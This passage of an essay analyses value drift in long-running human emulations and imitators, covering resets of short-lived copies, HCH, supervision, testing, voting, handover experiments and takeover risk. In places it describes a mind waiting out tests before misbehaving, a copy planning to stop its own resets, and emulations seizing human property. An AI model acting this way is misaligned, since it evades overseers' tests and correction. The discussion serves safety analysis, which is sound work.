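An era's values also vary from person to person. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 866 questions based on texts from 1831 to 1930, many of which required an answer from a particular point of view. One asked how important the British politician Thomas Macaulay had been to Western education in India. An Indian nationalist historian stressed in 1922 that Indians had set up a college long before Macaulay wrote on the subject. A colonial report of 1882 had given Macaulay the credit, so a model that averaged the two views would not represent either.

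The best period model in the test was Talkie-1930, which was trained on English text published before 1930. It was better than the modern models in its group at recognizing authentic answers, but much worse than the leading commercial models at writing its own. On questions that required a passage in a given voice, it scored 33 out of 100, compared with 72 for the best modern model and about 90 for real historical writing. The modern models wrote fluently but tended to caricature the past, such as by making women too pious. If asked to imitate Sewall, they might portray him as a stern Puritan and leave out that he was a judge who publicly repented.

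Caricature matters because people may believe a model's portrayal of the past. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had 240 people talk to either Talkie or a modern model and guess its moral opinions. After people talked to Talkie, their average rating of how much their predecessors a century ago valued kindness and honesty fell from 5.5 to 4.7 out of 7. After people talked to the modern model, the rating fell by only about 0.15. Yakura and colleagues caution that talking to a model like Talkie does not establish what people in 1930 believed.

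Even a perfect model of these texts would mostly represent people who published books. Nearly 98% of the training text for the 1913 model came from one collection of books at Harvard's library. A servant in Sewall's house would have had little influence on a model of 1700, and the enslaved people Sewall wanted to free would have had even less.

### Keeping up with a living original

Re-synchronising avoids the gaps in old records, because the designers can ask a living person what she values. Cole Wyeth, who proposes building safe AI by imitating individual people, expects an emulation to drift away from its original without precautions. He thinks it would need to re-synchronise constantly, studying the original person just to understand her goals perfectly, and that even then it might not share them.

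Wyeth is right to separate these two problems. Studying the original would help only if the emulation still wanted to serve her, or if its overseers replaced its drifted values with hers.

The faster an emulation runs, the harder it is to re-synchronise with its original. At 1,000 times human speed, an emulation that met its original once a week would live for about 19 years between meetings. At a yearly stability of .98, its values would then correlate at only about .68 with those it had at the last meeting. Daily meetings would raise this to about .95, but the original would have to answer questions every day for the rest of her life.

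Those meetings would probably change her as well. She might come to rely on a copy of herself that had been thinking for decades longer than she had, while the copy still treated her answers as an independent guide to what it should value. If each trusted the other as much as itself, the factor in the mathematical model would be 1, which is the threshold. With slightly more trust on either side, they would grow ever more certain of whatever they had happened to think at first.

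## Can short-lived copies and resets prevent drift?

If an emulation cannot keep up with a living original, engineers could instead reset it to a recording of itself. They would test the emulation, save its state, start a new copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy when the task was finished. Each reset would erase whatever the last copy experienced, along with any change in its values.

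The saved state doesn't have to change at all. As *AGI and Lock-in* points out, error-correcting storage with backups in many places could preserve a mind's data for millions of years. Only a running copy can drift, and it has little time to do so in a short run. At the yearly stability of .98 used earlier, a person typically moves about a fifth of a standard deviation in a year, but only about 0.006 standard deviations in eight hours.

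Resets do less to prevent sudden upheavals. At the illustrative rate of 0.2% a year, a thousand years of work would include about two upheavals, whether one emulation did it all or a million copies did about eight hours each. But a short-lived copy that turned against its employers would be gone within hours, which is enough unless it could do irreversible harm in that time.

### Copies that accept deletion

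Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, came to this method partly through economics. People work much better when they are fresh and interested, so an employer would save an emulation at its best moment and start every short job from that saved state. If a job needed preparation, one copy could learn the material, and the employer would then save and duplicate that copy. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour or so.

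The same routine would make the copies' values more predictable. Copies from one saved state all start with the same loyalties, so testers could learn about the rest by examining a few exhaustively, both in staged situations and by inspecting their software. The copies would then be deleted before experience had changed them. They would have to accept this. Shulman used the term "superorganism" for a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims. He expected such groups to outcompete emulations that wanted to go on living, and he recognized that a tyrant could staff a police force with one.

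The learning that goes into a prepared copy may change its values, just as any other experience may, so testers would have to start again with each new saved state. If engineers made every saved state from the one before, they would in effect be running a single long-lived emulation with pauses.

Hanson (2011), in *Shulman On Superorgs*, objected that relying on brief copies of one central mind could greatly reduce innovation. If one copy adapts to plumbing and another to law, there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. An emulation chosen for the best average performance across jobs may also be much worse at each job than a specialist. Designers who fear drift might accept these drawbacks, but they would then have to compete with people who let their emulations gain experience.

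### Leaving a book for the next copy

A later online discussion considered resetting a single emulation every subjective hour. Engineers would scan an ethical and brilliant scientist, a "Gandhi-Einstein", and run the emulation at very high speed with the mission of taking over the world to make AI safe. It could leave its successor any information it liked, but only in a virtual book or library.

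One participant asked how anyone could know that an hour was short enough. Another replied that certainty was unnecessary, because an hour offers much less opportunity for moral drift than a thousand years. That is true of the copy's own experience, but the book is a harder problem. Each copy would need time to read it, so as the book grew, the engineers would have to lengthen the copies' lives or get less and less work from them. A participant suggested letting each copy live for a week. A longer life would give a copy more time to decide that it did not want to be reset, and it could then write its successors a plan for preventing resets.

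Christiano's HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", avoids a single long chain of successors. A person, Hugh, answers a question with the help of a machine, which answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. To prove a hard theorem, Hugh might ask the machine to prove three simpler statements that together imply it. A simulated Hugh would work on each statement and could divide it again. Any question a Hugh passes on has to be smaller than the one he received, or the process never ends.

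If each Hugh asked ten questions, a tree with ten levels would contain about 1.1 billion Hughs, each working for only a day. One participant in a discussion of HCH guessed that such a tree might get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, but said that most people were less optimistic. A sceptic replied that a day is too short even to become fluent in calculus.

HCH suits learned imitators because developers can record many people working for a day, and a model that imitates only a day's work never has to guess what someone would think at age 300. But answers still pass from one copy of Hugh to another. If the chain of questions has no end, the definition of HCH even allows a "universal answer" that persuades everyone who reads it to repeat it.

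### Supervisors and tests

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden and colleagues describe an institution that would consult freshly started minds on its hardest decisions. Because most work needs more experience than a fresh copy has, they suggest giving minds that have run for a long time as little power as possible and having less-changed copies supervise them.

In research, for example, the institution would look for the smallest change to a trusted mind that gave it the necessary skill, and would test the result. The researcher could then spend as long as the problem required, but copies that had spent much less time on it would have to approve every new insight or design. These copies could not always tell whether a step was valuable, but they might well recognize one that would be catastrophic. This arrangement suits engineering better than ethics, because the young Thomas, who believed slavery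 was natural, would have vetoed abolition if he had supervised his older self.

The institution would also keep testing its minds as they learned. Testers could simulate high-stakes situations, such as a crisis in which the mind has a pivotal role, far more often than they occur in life. If the testers were at least as capable as the mind they were testing, they should notice anything that would reveal the simulation to it. However, they could not easily simulate thirty years of experience, and a mind that knew this could wait thirty years before misbehaving.

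One answer is to supervise a mind closely whenever it meets a situation that testers could not have staged. Another is to examine its internal workings. With an emulation, testers could hold thousands of conversations, each with a separate copy, and put some copies under stress or give them simulated drugs. Software could monitor the simulated brains for signs of lying during these tests.

Testers who studied an argument that had changed a mind's values might find it persuasive too. If even a few of them were unaffected and raised the alarm, the institution could reset both the mind and the testers. It could also have testers monitor only selected parts of the mind's thinking, so they could see that its goals had changed without learning why.

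### What a vote can do

Finnveden and colleagues also suggest taking a majority vote among many minds with slightly different backgrounds. Suppose each of five copies has drifted with a probability of 0.1, independently of the others. At least three of them have drifted with a probability of

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086.

With eleven copies, the chance that a majority has drifted falls to about 0.0003. But if all the copies drift together, it stays at 0.1 no matter how many there are. Most real cases would fall in between. Suppose a shared flaw makes every copy drift 2% of the time, and independent causes bring each copy's total risk up to 10%. With five copies, a majority would then have drifted about 2.5% of the time, and adding more copies could not reduce that below 2%.

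Voting also requires that most copies are still sound. If each copy has a 60% chance of having drifted in the same direction, there is a 68% chance that a majority of five have, so a vote is less reliable than a single copy. Voting can therefore supplement short runs but not replace them.

Copies of one person share all the flaws that person had when scanned. One critic of *AGI and Lock-in* imagined a civilization permanently committed to creating pleasure. One of its AIs finds an argument for a new design that supposedly produces twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument is wrong, but it exploits a reasoning flaw that all the AIs share, so they would all vote for the design.

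A vote can even amplify such a flaw. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's disaster case, a change of wording raised the share of philosophers who chose the gamble from 32% to 79%. If random panels of five philosophers had decided by majority vote, the gamble would have won about 19% of the time with the first wording and 93% with the second. Giving panel members different wordings would reduce this effect, provided somebody knew that the wording mattered.

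The reply to the critic was that a civilization could repeat its thinking under many conditions and have many different people and AIs review the arguments. Emulations of several people would share fewer flaws than copies of one person. But their values would differ from the start, so a split vote might only reflect disagreement among the originals.

### A 10,000-hour project in eight-hour lives

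Suppose a project takes 10,000 hours of work and each copy lives for eight hours. If the copies needed no preparation, 1,250 of them could do it. If each first spent two hours reading its predecessors' notes, it would have six left for work, and the project would need 1,667 copies.

In two hours, a copy could read about 29,000 words at 240 words a minute. By the end of the project, those words would have to cover more than 1,600 earlier shifts, at about 17 words each. The copies could keep fuller notes, but reading them would soon use up the time for work. If every shift added one minute of reading, the 481st copy would spend its whole life reading. The project would stop after about 1,920 hours of useful work, less than a fifth of what it needed.

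So somebody has to keep condensing the notes, and what they leave out depends partly on what they think matters. Let *x* be how far a copy's values have moved from the original's by the end of its shift. Suppose the notes pass on a fraction *k* of the previous copy's change, and the work itself adds a small push *b* in the same direction every time. Then

next copy's *x* = *k* × this copy's *x* + *b*.

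The change levels off at 2*b* if *k* is 0.5 and at 10*b* if *k* is 0.9. If the notes pass on everything, the change never levels off, and the last of the 1,667 copies has moved by 1,667*b*. In that case, resets would slow the work without preventing any drift.

For a project of this size, resets may not be worth the trouble. A single emulation working eight hours a day would finish in about three and a half years, and its values should still correlate at about .93 with its starting values. The case for resets is stronger if the work lasts centuries or puts unusual pressure on people's values, as great power may do. But a project lasting centuries would also have far more notes to condense.

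### Experiments with handing over work

In 2018 a research group called Ought had programmers solve mathematical puzzles in relay. Each player had ten minutes with the notes and code before a new player took over. *Solving math problems by relay* (Goldhaber and Evans) reports that 103 volunteers started 40 problems and spent 48 hours on them in total. They solved four, although one person working alone would have needed about 20 to 90 minutes for each. One faulty line of code survived to the end of a chain of 41 players because nobody could find it in ten minutes.

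One player recalled that reading ten pages of notes took all his time. He made the most progress when an earlier player had left him a step he could do without understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

The organizers did not rigorously compare the results with those of people working alone. The players were inexperienced, and only 25 of the 40 problems had chains of more than five people. Copies of one person would probably understand each other's notes better than strangers do, and each copy would have eight hours instead of ten minutes. But each puzzle would have filled at most nine ten-minute turns, whereas the 10,000-hour project would fill well over a thousand eight-hour lives.

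Engineers now build AI systems that work in a similar way, because language models use earlier text less reliably as it grows longer. *Improving Coherence and Persistence in Agentic AI for System Optimization* (2026) describes one such system, Engram. Each agent (a model that carries out a task in many steps) works until it has done what it can, then leaves a digest of its findings and a full archive for a new agent to start from. Engram is meant to improve research, which is a separate matter from whether an agent's goals persist.

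*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) measured how much knowledge such handovers lose. Every model tested lost some, mostly because each agent wrote its notes from the previous agent's notes. The proposed explanation is that notes contain conclusions but omit observations whose importance the writer had not yet seen. If values are handed over this way, a copy could inherit the conclusion "these people's complaints can be ignored" without the complaints, and so have no basis for disagreeing.

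The paper recommends giving the original record to whoever writes the next summary. For an AI system, this requires only storage, but an emulation would have to find time to read the record. Copies could at least look up the evidence for the conclusions they doubted most.

The most direct evidence on goals comes from *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), which tested recent language models in a simulated stock-trading task. Most kept to their assigned goal even under deliberate pressure. But when they took over from a weaker model and were given the record of its drift, they often drifted too. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted. An assigned trading goal is much shallower than a person's values, and the models were given a record of actions instead of condensed notes. Still, the experiment shows that a successor can keep to its goal when tested alone and drift after inheriting another model's record.

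### Which work survives being split up?

Armstrong's ten theorems would be well suited to splitting, because the copies could divide a proof between them and fresh copies could check the parts. In later experiments by Ought, people who saw only one step of an argument still identified some bad arguments by finding an implausible step. That is encouraging for checking work, but an argument can go wrong in a way that no single step reveals.

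In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky objects that short-lived copies might together do work that none of them has time to understand. He imagines copies that know only arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day, and then end. Together they are supposed to invent an advanced method for training neural networks. If they succeeded, no copy would understand the method, so none could tell whether the group was using it for good or evil, and each copy's decency would have no influence on the result.

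Christiano replied that he did not assume a system made of good parts would be good. He thinks harmful aims come from particular kinds of optimization, and hopes to combine the copies in ways that avoid that optimization. He also proposed experiments to find out which tasks people can divide. Yudkowsky's example is extreme, since designers could copy an expert mathematician instead of someone who knows only arithmetic. But an expert who lives for a day would face the same problem with ideas that take a year to learn.

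Moral reflection is probably the task least suited to being split among short-lived copies. Suppose copies of the doctor from the first section have done four centuries of moral philosophy and concluded that she should care less about strangers. A fresh copy has two hours to read their notes. If she accepts the conclusion because she trusts the earlier copies, she adopts their changed values. If she rejects whatever she would have rejected on the day of the scan, the four centuries of work have achieved nothing. She could try to check the arguments, but two hours is hardly long enough, and if she had years to study them she would no longer be a short-lived copy.

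### Does deletion wrong the copies?

Using short-lived copies for the 10,000-hour project would end 1,667 minds, whereas a single emulation could do the work and go on living. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) discuss an imaginary emulation named Emma, whose makers keep returning her to her most productive states and create short-lived copies of her to solve parts of problems. Bradley and Saad argue that deleting the copies plausibly wrongs them. Deletion leaves nothing of a copy, while a person might survive losing some memories.

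The company could claim self-defence, since Emma might become dangerous. Bradley and Saad answer that many of the copies threaten nobody when they are deleted, and that the company knowingly created any danger there is. The company might also give the copies pleasant lives to make up for deleting them. Bradley and Saad reply that past kindness does not excuse a wrong, and that benefiting one copy does not compensate another.

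Shulman thought some people would not regard deletion as death. On Parfit's view of what matters in survival, deleting a copy and restarting from a state saved the night before might be no worse than forgetting an evening's drinking. Others might accept deletion as a soldier accepts death, provided the remaining copies carried on with what they cared about. The comparison with a lost evening works best when only one copy runs at a time. If a hundred copies work side by side and 99 of them end, each of the 99 may feel that somebody else is getting her future.

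In the discussion of Gandhi-Einstein, one participant called the resets mass murder. Another said he would volunteer, after some shorter trials. Someone proposed choosing a person enlightened in the Buddhist sense, who would not be troubled by the loss of a self. But the Tibetan monastics described earlier denied having a lasting self and still feared death, so even such a person might fear the resets.

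Consent would answer part of the objection. Hanson notes that emulations could agree to the terms of a copy's life before the copy exists. But a copy might change her mind within hours, and her employers would then have to delete her against her will or give up the safeguard. Shulman also expected trainers to strengthen emulations' willingness to be deleted. Bradley and Saad argue that consent to constant surveillance is worth little if it comes from earlier deception and brainwashing, and the same seems true of consent to deletion.

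Finnveden and colleagues accept that frequent resets would raise severe ethical problems for human minds. They think it may be possible to design AI systems that resets do not harm, but that would not help an emulation of a person. Engineers could instead store each copy at the end of its shift and run it again later, in retirement, which would keep most of the safety benefit while the copies were in storage. But somebody would have to pay to run 1,667 retired emulations, and a copy that was never run again would be no better off than a deleted one.

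## Does drift make long-running imitations more or less dangerous?

Resets are little help with work that takes one mind centuries, so anyone who wants such work done has to accept some change in values. The danger depends on what the imitation can do with its new values and on whether the alternatives are safer.

### A small risk, repeated

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson hopes that emulations would treat ordinary humans much as workers now treat the retired. We don't kill retired people and take their property, partly because that would threaten the legal and financial systems everyone relies on, and partly because we know and like many of them. In a 2016 review on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan objected that emulations would live through millennia in one human year. He calculated that even if each generation of emulations had only a 0.5% chance of seizing what humans own, the chance per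 human year would be around 40%.

This is the cumulative formula used earlier for sudden changes of values, and it gives a 40% chance after about a hundred generations. Caplan doesn't say how long a generation lasts. At 1,000 times human speed, with a new generation every 25 subjective years, there would be only 40 generations in a human year, and the chance would be 18%. It would still reach 40% after about two and a half years.

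The more important assumption is that the chances are independent, so that each generation is as likely to turn on humanity as the last. If there were instead a 0.5% chance that emulations are hostile from the start, and otherwise they never became hostile, a hundred generations would be no more dangerous than one. If the risk started at 0.5% per generation but halved every ten generations, because living peacefully with humans became a habit, the total risk would never exceed about 7%. But if emulations gradually stopped caring about humans, and the risk rose from 0.5% by a hundredth of a percentage point each generation, the total would reach 63% after a hundred generations.

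Caplan's calculation shows that long exposure is dangerous even if no emulation's values ever change. Drift adds to the danger only if it raises the risk per generation, and it could also lower that risk.

Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that he had offered "a reasonable hope", not a guarantee. He could say little about what would happen after the year or two he expects the age of emulations to last. This doesn't answer Caplan's calculation, and Caplan, again on Econlib, asked him directly whether it was wrong and why. Caplan also claimed there that humans would probably be wiped out within a year, but his own figures don't support this, because a 40% chance is less than even and people can lose their property without losing their lives.

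Hanson's reasons for hope depend partly on emulations' self-interest, so those reasons could still hold after a good deal of drift. An emulation that no longer cared about humans might still respect their property rights because it owned property too. Social ties between emulations and humans look weaker, since a fast emulation would experience a long wait for each human reply.

Caplan doesn't expect the disaster, because he thinks employers would copy only the most docile people. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson replies that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots, and asks for evidence that docile workers do better. Even if Caplan is right about whom employers would choose, that choice only determines what the emulations are like at first.

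Employers would also keep choosing whom to copy, which can change a population's values even if no individual's values change. Suppose half of all emulations care about humans and half don't, and those who don't are slightly better workers, so their numbers grow 1% faster each subjective year. After 500 years they would make up more than 99% of the population. In *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations*, Oesterheld lists many such pressures, along with changes that might come from how emulations live. Emulations would have no reason to farm animals, so they might care more about animals than we do. They might also care less about suffering in others if they seldom suffer themselves. He thinks such arguments should shift anyone's estimates by a few percentage points at most, so they give little idea of whether the overall change would be good for humans.

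### Values in unfamiliar conditions

Wei Dai worries about a failure that could happen without drift. Machine-learning systems often work well on inputs like those they trained on and badly on anything else, and he sees no reason to expect human values to be different. He came to suspect that people behave sensibly only in a small, ill-defined region of possible situations and often behave badly outside it.

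One of his examples is a player who discovers that a computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. May she switch it off? Does it help if she saves the game first but never means to resume it, or if identical creatures live in other copies of the game? Few people have reliable intuitions about this, and leaving the game on isn't a safe choice either, because it might waste resources that could do far more good. An emulation would face similar questions about itself and its copies from its first day.

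Another participant thought the comparison with machine learning was weaker than it looked, because people can reason explicitly and should notice when they are out of their depth. Wei Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning can check each other, but he thought they could also fail together, as they do in cults, and that some wrong arguments may be extremely persuasive. Someone else trusted instinct more than reflection. A person may conclude from a grand theory that killing a whole class of people would bring about a golden age, yet still feel instinctively that it is wrong. An emulation that reflected for centuries would have plenty of time to argue itself out of that feeling.

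If Wei Dai is right, stable values are not enough for safety, because a fresh copy with exactly the original's values might still judge an unfamiliar case badly. Some change might even help, if it came from adapting gradually to new conditions. The virtual surroundings he favours might make emulations safer than living humans, because nobody would push them into situations they were not ready for. He worries most about power and novelty arriving faster than moral development can keep up.

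### Handing the world to the next generation

We already leave the world to people whose values we can't predict. A medieval bishop would have been appalled by modern Europe, yet few people today think he should have been able to prevent it. Hanson argues that human cultures can already express a very wide range of values, and he doesn't see why people who worry about drift should worry about AI in particular. Steven Byrnes has suggested that if an AI had social and moral instincts like ours, people might endorse whatever it came to want, just as they trust their grandchildren to make choices they can't foresee. He called this a cop-out, though he thought it had a precedent.

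The precedent of change between generations is a good reason not to treat every change in values as a disaster, but it applies less well to a long-running imitation than to grandchildren. Grandchildren overlap with their grandparents for decades and can argue with them. There are also many of them, and they disagree with one another, so no single person's change in values decides everything. Human biology probably keeps their values within limits too. An emulation would share those limits as long as nobody edited its simulated brain, but a learned imitator might not.

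Wei Dai replied that he is happy to leave the future to the next generation only if it can't do anything irreversible. Until now, later generations have been able to repair many of the mistakes of earlier ones. He expects AI to end that quickly, by letting people make their values permanent or do damage that nobody can undo.

### Too little drift

If values are bad, perfect stability would be worse than drift. Francisco Franco ruled Spain as a dictator until he died in 1975, and three years later the country had a democratic constitution. An emulation of Franco with secure backups might never have died or mellowed. Shulman warned in 2010 that groups of loyal copies could help override human values, although he thought they might also solve problems that need worldwide cooperation. He, Finnveden and Riedel later argued in *AGI and Lock-in* that advanced AI could let an institution preserve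 and enforce its values for millions of years. This is lock-in, where a set of values controls the future and can no longer change.

Suppose the designers of an all-powerful imitation have a 20% chance of giving it bad values. If they freeze those values, it has a 20% chance of ruling badly forever. If its values can change, good values might have a 1% chance of turning bad in any decade, and bad values a 10% chance of recovering. By the formula used earlier for radicalization, it would then rule badly about 9% of the time, so drift is safer with these invented figures.

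However, a ruler whose values have temporarily changed for the worse could use its power to prevent them from changing back. Suppose one change of values in a hundred produces a ruler who blocks all further changes. The chance of this happening within 200 changes is 87%. Drift can therefore end in lock-in, and the values most likely to last are those whose holders refuse to reconsider them, whether or not the values are good. Wei Dai points out that someone who hopes to learn more about morality has to stay open to persuasion, and so to manipulation, while someone who thinks he has nothing left to learn can have his AI block every message that might change his mind.

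Preventing drift altogether would also have drawbacks. Hanson fears that a civilization determined to prevent it might refuse to settle other stars, because it could not control how distant colonists changed. He would accept some drift to avoid that. Others would rather wait until people understand values well enough to tell good changes from bad ones. A few centuries of caution would be a tiny part of a future that could last a billion years, but someone would have to make sure the caution ended.

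### Would it still look after its original?

Most of these arguments concern humanity as a whole. Cole Wyeth asks a narrower question, whether an emulation would be an aligned successor to the person scanned, meaning a more capable agent that still acts on her behalf. He distinguishes two claims:

- **Weak upload sufficiency:** a typical emulation cares "at least a little bit" about its original.
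- **Strong upload sufficiency:** it is possible to make an emulation's aims match the original's almost perfectly, even to the point where it acts only on the wishes she had before the scan.

Wyeth is confident of the weak claim. If an emulation of an ordinary person gained control of the world, he expects it would protect that person rather than take her apart for raw materials. He thinks the strong claim is roughly true of some people but not others. He makes exceptions for emulations that were tortured, or that went insane from being run 10,000 times faster than everything around them.

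He expects that if drift goes unchecked over a long run, an emulation that once shared its original's aims almost perfectly would come to care about her only a little, or in some cases perhaps not at all.

One reader doubted even the weak claim. He thought his own values had already changed over the past ten years, and that a faster copy would diverge sooner. Wyeth answered that people usually endorse how they have changed, and that he felt protective towards the person he was ten or fifteen years ago. The reader attributed most of that endorsement to people valuing whatever they currently value, and guessed that only about a tenth of it reflected changes the earlier self would have approved of in advance. He could easily imagine a version of himself, hundreds of years later, that would horrify him.

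People's affection for who they were fifteen years ago is weak evidence that an emulation would still care about its original after five hundred years. An earlier self also can't make demands, while a living original might want her house back or ask the emulation to stop. Still, an emulation with vast resources could keep one person safe and comfortable using very little of them, so even slight concern for her might be enough.

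Preserving a person's values might not be enough to make an emulation safe for everyone else. One reader pointed out that some people's values are already dangerous, and that someone would gladly build a hell and fill it with sinners. A perfectly faithful emulation of that person would be a catastrophe, and drift would probably improve it. Wyeth's answer is to emulate more than ten people, and eventually perhaps everyone, so that the decent ones can band together against the rest as they do now. The reader also expected companies that built only human minds to lose to companies that built stranger, more capable ones. Wyeth hopes that regulation or an early lead would prevent this.

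### A drifting mind or a fixed goal

The usual alternative to an imitation is a system that pursues a fixed goal, which is its designers' best guess at human values. That goal need not drift, but it can be wrong from the start.

Suppose people need health, freedom and friendship, and that a society's wellbeing is the cube root of the three amounts multiplied together. With 100 units of effort to share out, the best plan spends a third on each. If the designers leave friendship out of a powerful optimizer's goal, it will spend nothing on friendship, and wellbeing will fall to zero as soon as it takes charge. An imitation that begins with the right priorities but gives friendship 2% less weight each year does much better at first. After 34 years, friendship has half the weight of the others, and wellbeing is only 5% below its best. The loss reaches a third after 114 years and about 95% after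 500.

The comparison changes if the designers remember friendship but give it half the weight it deserves. The fixed system then loses 5% and gets no worse, so after 34 years it rules better than the drifting one. A fixed goal is therefore most dangerous when it leaves something out, while drift is most dangerous over long periods. Such omissions are easy to make because nobody has managed to write a complete list of what people value. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut argues that unfamiliar conditions are inevitable and that no one can design or learn a universally correct reward function (the rule that scores an AI's behaviour) in advance.

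A wrong fixed goal may be easier to notice than drift, because a society without friendship, for example, would look obviously broken. But people might notice only after the system had enough power to act on its goal fully. Drift may cause no such obvious failure, because the imitation would go on giving human-sounding reasons and the people who listened to it every day might change along with it. Its overseers could still consult a fresh copy made from the original scan.

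A system that cares only about a fixed goal has the same reason to resist correction as a person with settled goals. People sometimes accept that they were wrong, and an emulation of a modest person might let others overrule it. But people also cling to power, and modesty can drift too. Designers could reduce any advantage emulations have here by building goal-directed systems to be less sure of their goals. Plaut's research agenda is about AI that detects unfamiliar conditions and responds cautiously, for example by asking for help. Such a system would still need someone to ask, and after a few centuries that might be an imitation of a human.

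### A theorem, a decade and a thousand years

Whether drift makes an imitation too dangerous to use depends on how long the imitation runs, how broad its question is, how many copies share the work, how much power they hold and whether anyone can undo their mistakes. The table applies these conditions to three jobs. The first two rows use the yearly stability of .98 and the illustrative 0.2% yearly chance of a sudden reversal.

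| | A week on a theorem | A decade of research | A thousand years of moral reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with starting values | Above .99 | About .82 | Near 0, or .50 with a fixed core |
| Chance that one copy's values suddenly reverse | 0.004% | 2% | 86% |
| Breadth of the question | One statement to prove | Many technical choices, some moral ones | Everything that matters |
| Who can check the answer | Any mathematician | Other experts, in part | Nobody, without repeating much of the reflection |
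| Power held | Almost none | As much as its designs receive | Total, if the result is binding |
| Can people undo a mistake? | Yes | Usually, if they test before they build | No |

Drift hardly matters for the theorem. Armstrong was right to be comfortable with this case. Any danger would come from faults the copy had when it started.

The decade of research is safe enough under supervision. If a hundred copies each worked for ten years, the chance that at least one had turned against its employers would be 86%, the same as for one mind over a thousand years. But on average only two of the hundred would have turned, and the others could catch them, as long as nothing had turned them all at once. The main risk is in what they are designing. If it is a more powerful AI, a bad choice might be impossible to undo, so living people should have to approve each design before anyone runs it. This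 would not add much time. The ten years of work would take less than four days at 1,000 times human speed, and a month of human checking would be short by the standards of most engineering projects.

A thousand years of moral reflection with binding results fails every condition. Starting a hundred copies would help little, because they would share the same blind spots. If the only alternative were an equally powerful system with a crude fixed goal, the imitation might still be the better choice, but that would be a reason to look for a third option. The simplest third option is to make the results advisory. At 1,000 times human speed, the run would take one year of outside time, and people could then spend decades debating its conclusions before acting on any. The debate might change people's values too, but they could try the new ideas on a small scale first and abandon any that turned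 out badly.
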